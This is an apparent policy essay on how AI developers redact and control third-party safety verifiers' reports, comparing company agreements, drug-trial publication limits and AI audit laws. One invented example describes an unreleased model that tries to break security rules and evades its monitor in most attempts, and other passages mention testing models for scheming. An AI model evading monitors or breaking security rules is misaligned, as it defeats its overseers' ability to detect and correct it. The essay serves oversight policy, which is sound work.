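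METR could share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to protect.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed had a wide range, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Whether this acceleration will continue depends heavily on bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power. Readers were therefore told that METR had found no clear obstacle, but they didn't get the analysis they would need to check that conclusion.

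Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that describing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

This is a serious argument, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could do harm. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. The loss is greater than usual because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers might have interpreted it differently from METR, but they couldn't see it. Anthropic could have reduced the problem by showing the unredacted report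 to a government institute or a second verifier, which could then have said publicly whether it agreed with METR.

METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

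This project shows how much a developer may remove when its contract lets it redact anything that is not public, even when the verifier is allowed to criticise the developer. McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedded evaluation that Anthropic had announced in October, so it does not test the narrower redaction rules that apply to METR's embedded team.

### OpenAI's November agreements

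OpenAI agreed different terms with each of its four assessors. Apollo Research's terms, which thezvi quotes, are the best documented. Apollo's two planned reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still judge them.

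This is a large improvement on the 2025 contracts, which let OpenAI refuse publication altogether. The main weakness, as with OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access, is that the permitted grounds are broad and Apollo would struggle to prove that OpenAI had another motive.

The agreement is stricter about what employees say. Apollo can't publish what it learns from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, or look for proof in the company's records. If OpenAI declined and Apollo found no proof, Apollo would have to leave the claim out. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to give an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

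Some check on what employees say is reasonable, because people may misremember events or know only part of a story, and a published accusation can harm a colleague who has no chance to reply. But employees are most useful to a verifier when they know something that isn't documented. The rule also requires OpenAI to confirm allegations against itself, and independent proof may depend on records that OpenAI can withhold.

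Asking for an attestation could also expose the employee. If Apollo has spoken to only a few people about a particular test, OpenAI may be able to guess who mentioned the missed deadline. METR's proposal for private interviews would offer little protection if the evaluator then had to take each important statement back to the company. A better rule might let the verifier publish a statement that two employees had made separately, with a clear warning that the company disputed it or had not confirmed it.

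Thezvi reports a different restriction for Transluce, which will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. A serious gap in the alignment tests that Transluce is examining could matter long before a model's release, because OpenAI's staff and agents would already be using the model. If the restriction works as thezvi describes, the public would learn nothing from Transluce about such a model while it stayed inside the company.

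Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company will also publish what it discovers. A promise to publish some discoveries is weaker than a promise to publish a verdict, because Goodfire and OpenAI could publish the most interesting results and leave out the most worrying ones.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and makes the final decision on much of what they investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Different levels of access can make sense when assessors do different work, but different rights to publish are harder to justify, because readers need to know about a serious problem whichever assessor finds it.

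### How the terms compare

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is stricter than any of these agreements because it allows redactions only if they are time-limited and protect critical interests. It also asks companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements. Its demand for direct contact with the board would also help, since directors could still see evidence the developer had removed from the public version.

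The letter does not specify how long redaction may take, who settles disputes, or whether the developer must eventually release what it removed. It lists intellectual property as a critical interest but does not specify how important a secret must be to qualify. Anthropic could plausibly defend most of its November redactions under the letter, so the remaining protection would be the public's knowledge that it had made them.

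Under AEF-1, the evaluator decides how to present its results, which is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's need for approval, whatever the reasons for it. The principles Apollo Research published on 30 September centre on "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". In a claim-based assessment, the verifier tests specific statements. For example, Apollo plans to test whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions. Readers know from the start which questions the verifier set out to answer, so they can more easily notice a missing result.

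The table compares the main terms. The Forum's letter is a proposal, and the others are actual arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? | Can the verifier disclose this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Yes | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | One excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential |
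| METR's four-company pilot | Not the industry report, but a company could withdraw silently beforehand | Any of its non-public information | METR did so only for redactions it considered highly relevant |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | Not publicly known |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | METR could share its general conclusions freely | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on it |
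| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No | Narrowly defined information | Yes, and it can dispute the redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |
| The Forum's letter | No | Information that threatens a few critical interests | Yes |

### Publication limits in drug trials

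Drug companies have long had similar powers over researchers. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the protocols (the plans researchers write before a trial begins) for 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols limited the researchers' right to publish. In half of the 44, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits.

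Kasenda and colleagues (2016) found much the same in a larger sample of 647 industry-sponsored trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. About 70% of the protocols described an agreement on publication. In 86% of those, the company could at least review the manuscript, and in some cases it could block publication. The resulting journal articles very rarely mentioned the agreements.

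Both studies count sponsors' powers but not how often sponsors used them, so they don't show how many results the companies suppressed. A right to review is also much weaker than a right to refuse publication. But the studies do show that researchers rarely told readers about such powers, even in a field with peer review and established rules on conflicts of interest. If AI verifiers do the same, readers will often be unable to tell whether a developer approved a report or only saw it in advance.

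Oostrom found evidence that sponsors of psychiatric drug trials gained most of their advantage by leaving disappointing results unpublished. This is a reason to worry more about developers blocking reports than about them changing a few sentences.

The best-known individual case is that of Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. In the late 1980s, the maker of Synthroid, a drug for people with an underactive thyroid, paid her to compare it with three competing versions of levothyroxine, its active ingredient. The company probably hoped to show that Synthroid was better. Dong found that all four were equivalent, which threatened sales of Synthroid because it cost more than the others.

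Dong's contract said she could not publish without the company's written consent. The drug's later owner, Boots Pharmaceuticals, criticised her methods for years and complained to the university, which found only minor problems. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted her paper after peer review. In January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear, she withdrew it because Boots had threatened legal action and the university would not defend her in court.

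An employee of Boots then published a hostile reanalysis of her data in another journal, so doctors could read the company's criticism but not the study itself. The original paper appeared in April 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story and the company had dropped its opposition. Dong and her colleagues estimated that switching patients to cheaper versions could save Americans about $356 million a year.

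Boots may have sincerely believed that the study was flawed, but it could have published its criticism alongside the paper and let readers judge, just as a developer can publish a reply to a verifier's report. Instead, the contract let it block publication without persuading anyone that the study was flawed. The university's refusal to support Dong also mattered, because few researchers can afford to fight a large company alone. A small AI verifier would have the same problem, even if its contract clearly let it publish.

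### The same finding, redacted twice

In an invented example, a developer claims that its monitoring system catches at least 90% of a model's attempts to break security rules. A verifier runs 200 tests on an unreleased model. The model tries to break the rules in 14 of the tests, and the monitor catches three of the attempts, about 21%. If the claim were true and the attempts were independent, the chance of catching so few would be less than one in 100 million. The verifier concludes that the evidence contradicts the claim.

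The verifier's draft also explains how the model avoided the monitor and names the internal tool it used. The developer removes both details because it hasn't fixed the problem yet and an attacker could use them. Readers can still repeat the calculation, because they know what the developer claimed, how many attempts there were and how many the monitor caught. They are somewhat less able to judge whether the tests were realistic, but the conclusion still holds.

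In this case, a short disclosure is enough. The verifier should say that the developer removed details of the method for security reasons, that it agrees with the decision, and that its conclusion does not depend on those details. It should also say when the details will be published, perhaps 90 days later or as soon as the developer has fixed the problem.

Suppose the developer also removes the number of attempts, the number caught and the comparison with its claim, arguing that attackers would be bolder if they knew how often the monitor failed. The published version says only that the monitor caught some attempts and that the verifier identified areas for improvement. This is all true, but most readers would probably conclude that the monitor works reasonably well.

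A note that "some information has been redacted" would not correct that impression. Readers would need to know:

- that the developer removed the main result, and the reason it gave;
- that the evidence contradicted the developer's claim;
- whether the verifier agreed with the redaction;
- whether anyone outside the developer and the verifier has seen the full report.

The second item is the most important because it shows readers which way the redaction misleads them. The verifier could also replace the exact figure with a rougher one. "The monitor caught fewer than half of the attempts" would reveal little to an attacker but would still refute a claim that it caught 90%.

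Some of this information belongs in every report, even if the developer removed nothing. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluations, proposes that reports state what resources the evaluator had access to, how it protected the integrity of the process and what review took place. Readers could then tell a report with no redactions from one whose author was not allowed to mention them.

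If the developer objects that even the direction of the result is confidential, the verifier should refuse to put its name to the edited version. Apollo already has a rule against accepting work that would misrepresent its results. But refusing to publish could leave the public with nothing, which may be what the developer wants. The contract should therefore guarantee the verifier the right to publish one sentence, which the developer cannot remove, stating whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unresolved.

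## Which of these protections do laws require?

Laws require only a few of these protections, and most of those rules don't apply yet. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and forbid them to tie the auditor's pay to its findings. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI, but neither requires developers to hire one. No law or bill discussed below is known to set a notice period for ending a verifier's contract or to let a dismissed verifier publish what it found.

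### Audits, licences and contracts

A legislature can require developers to have audits. It can also license the verifiers that carry them out, which keeps out organisations that the state considers unqualified or compromised. Finally, it can regulate the contract between developer and verifier to limit what a developer can do to a verifier it has already hired, for instance by banning pay that depends on results.

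Requirements for annual audits and licensed auditors do not protect an auditor from being dismissed over a damaging draft. If a developer sees such a draft in October and dismisses the auditor, a law that only requires an annual audit gives the developer until the end of the year to find a more agreeable auditor. If the law also requires auditors to be licensed, the replacement must have a licence, but the developer still chooses the replacement.

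### Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The audits it requires start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. New York's RAISE Act also regulates frontier developers, but without required audits it has no mandatory auditor to protect.

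In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor's fee is the one exception, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that it cannot depend on the results. The ban clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in its client, but it may not rule out Accenture as Anthropic's auditor, because their joint business group may not count as a financial interest.

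The audit is fairly narrow. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed its framework even if that framework was weak. But the auditor gets good access, including to the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

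The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments, says the developer must also publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

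A developer might avoid publication by dismissing the auditor before it delivers a report, because the publication deadline is counted from the day the developer receives the report. Davis Wright Tremaine lists detailed requirements on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, but none on dismissal.

### California

California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 in September 2026. AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public register, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

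Registering is much easier than getting a licence. An auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and an account of its methods. The agency does not test whether the methods work, and it must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement.

An audit is covered if it examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of how well a model can hack would probably not count, so METR could run one without registering. A paid check on whether a developer follows its own safety framework would probably count, because California requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

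The independence rules are the strictest in any of these laws:

- An auditor may not take the work if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie by itself.
- It may not audit anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
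- The auditor may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had a material role in the subject of the audit.

These rules are much stricter than AEF-1, which mostly calls for disclosure. If they had applied to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator who was discussing a job with the company would have had to end the talks or leave the team. Accenture would struggle to argue that its joint business with Anthropic did not impair its independence. But licensed accountants and accountancy firms can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules.

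Legislators also removed a useful rule in earlier versions of the bill that barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can accept one the day after finishing the audit, if the two sides did not discuss it earlier.

AB 1405 doesn't expressly ban pay that depends on results, though a bonus for a clean report would probably fail the general test of independence. It sets no terms for ending the contract. The auditor has to describe any material gaps in its access in its report, but the report goes to the client, and nobody has to publish it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register, and refer the case to the attorney general. These penalties don't apply to a developer that puts pressure on its auditor.

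SB 813 adds an optional mark of quality for auditors. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating some of them "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on its findings. The agency must also consider whether the organisation manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control. It can suspend or withdraw a designation, for example over a conflict that impairs independence.

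Developers do not have to hire an IVO. One reason to do so is that a court may treat an audit under recognised standards as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm. An earlier version of the bill offered developers much more protection. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Removing this presumption gave developers less reason to seek certification, but also less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

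IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. They don't have to publish their assessments. The law also doesn't specify how a developer may end an IVO's contract, but it mentions "contractual safeguards" as a way of keeping an IVO free of the client's control. The agency could use that phrase to include notice periods and publication rights in its criteria.

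### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it does not require an outside evaluator. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

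Signatories to the code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The code does not list forbidden shareholdings or jobs for evaluators, or regulate their fees.

The code gives better protection to a separate group of evaluators, who get free access to models after release. A signatory may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules on matters such as users' data and public safety. The signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Cutting off a critic's account would presumably count as technical retaliation, so these evaluators have some protection against losing access even though the code has no rules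 on contracts.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's duties on general-purpose models. A company that ignores the code does not automatically breach the Act, but it has to show that it complies in some other way.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in July 2026, with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. In early September it was still a bill, and the latest entry in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) was its referral to two committees on 23 July.

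The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set two levels of requirements. Large frontier developers, defined as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million, would need an annual audit on terms much like those in Illinois. Very large ones, with at least $10 billion of spending and revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce for continuous assessment. The bill calls these verifiers IVOs, as California does, but they would need a licence to do the work, whereas California's designation is optional.

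To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, not only of its client. It would also have to report where its money came from. The ban on pay that depends on results appears only in the section on annual audits, so officials would have to write an equivalent rule for licensed verifiers.

The strongest protection is that a licensed verifier would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften or block it before the government had read it. The developer would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy that described and justified the redactions. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction was too broad could ask the department to review it. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, METR can only complain in public.

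The bill's sections on audits and verification have no rule about dismissal, but the reporting rules would make dismissing a verifier less useful to a developer. The verifier would decide how often to report, so if it had 30 days' notice, it could file a report before leaving. A developer that could dismiss it without notice might still prevent the report.

The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had verified proved not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this would make leniency risky for the verifier. It might also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable fault, since they would be less likely to lose their licence over a false alarm than over a missed fault. The US attorney general or participating state attorneys general could go to court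 to seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation from developers that broke the rules.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If it says no more about auditors than the press reported, a company could comply by hiring an auditor it partly owns.

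### How the texts compare

In the table, "silent" means the text has no rule on the point, and "none reported" means published accounts of the text mention no such rule.

| Instrument | Conflicts of interest | Payment | Ending the contract | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No financial interest in either direction | Cannot depend on results | None reported | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
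| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Bans impairing ties, auditing one's own work, job talks and some recent employees | Reasonable fee allowed; silent on pay that depends on results | Silent | Silent; the report goes to the client |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | IVO must manage conflicts and be free of the client's control | Market rates; cannot depend on results | Silent | Silent on assessments; IVO reports yearly on methods and funding |
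| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, since 2025) | Evaluators must be independent; no list of forbidden jobs or shareholdings | Silent on fees | Silent, but bans retaliation against evaluators of released models | The same evaluators can normally publish after 30 business days at most |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audits (bill) | No financial interest in either direction | Cannot depend on results | Silent | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
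| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers (bill) | Must be independent of the AI industry | Must disclose funding; silent on pay that depends on results | Silent | Government gets the report at once, the public a redacted copy within 30 days |
| White House Accord (voluntary, 2026) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Should the law set contract terms?

The main reason to set contract terms by law is that verifiers have too little bargaining power to get them on their own. If one verifier insists on a right to publish after dismissal, a developer can hire another that doesn't. A legal minimum would stop verifiers from competing for work by accepting weaker terms. It would also help a small nonprofit in a dispute with a company that can afford far more lawyers.

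The EU already has such rules for audits of online platforms. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with the annual independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for very large online platforms. The act bans fees that depend on the audit's result. An auditor may not sell related services to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

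Contract rules work best when the law already requires the developer to have an audit. If California made generous notice periods a condition of designation under SB 813, a developer could avoid them by hiring an auditor without the designation. It could not avoid similar rules this way under Illinois's audit requirement.

Critics of early regulation worry that nobody yet knows what a good AI audit looks like. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a draft of AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on. That comparison partly supports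 Bennett's argument, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against.

Her objection is serious for rules about methods. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. If the first audits in 2028 mostly check documents, document checks could become the accepted standard, and an auditor that wanted to examine a model's internals would have trouble justifying the cost to its client. AB 1405 partly allows for this by requiring recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. The FRONTIER Act would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence once its methods became obsolete.

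The objection is much weaker against rules on pay, dismissal and publication, because those rules don't depend on how a verifier tests a model. For example, a 90-day notice period would still make sense if every current test for scheming turned out to be useless.

Licensing could also shrink a field of only a few dozen organisations. The FRONTIER Act requires independence from the AI industry, which might exclude some of the best ones, depending on how officials treat free computing, evaluators' past jobs at developers, and donations from developers' staff, such as those Transluce accepts. The accountants' exemption in AB 1405 is another way rules can favour large firms, which already have compliance departments and can spread the costs over many clients.

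Supporters of the bill expect licensing to expand the field. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that guaranteed demand would attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. Fathom, which also backed SB 813, welcomed the bill as a first step toward a competitive market of verifiers.

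More demand would probably attract more people, but competition could make verifiers more lenient. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it covers only a "handful of companies". Licensed verifiers would therefore compete for very few clients, and each client could choose its verifier, much as Countrywide could choose its regulator before the financial crisis. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if officials could tell that a model was unsafe, and they might not be able to tell until it had caused harm.

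The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many licensed verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand, and what threatened their independence. These reports would show whether licensing was reducing the number of verifiers. Illinois could add rules on dismissal to SB 315 without waiting for the reports, since complying with those rules would cost a small verifier almost nothing.
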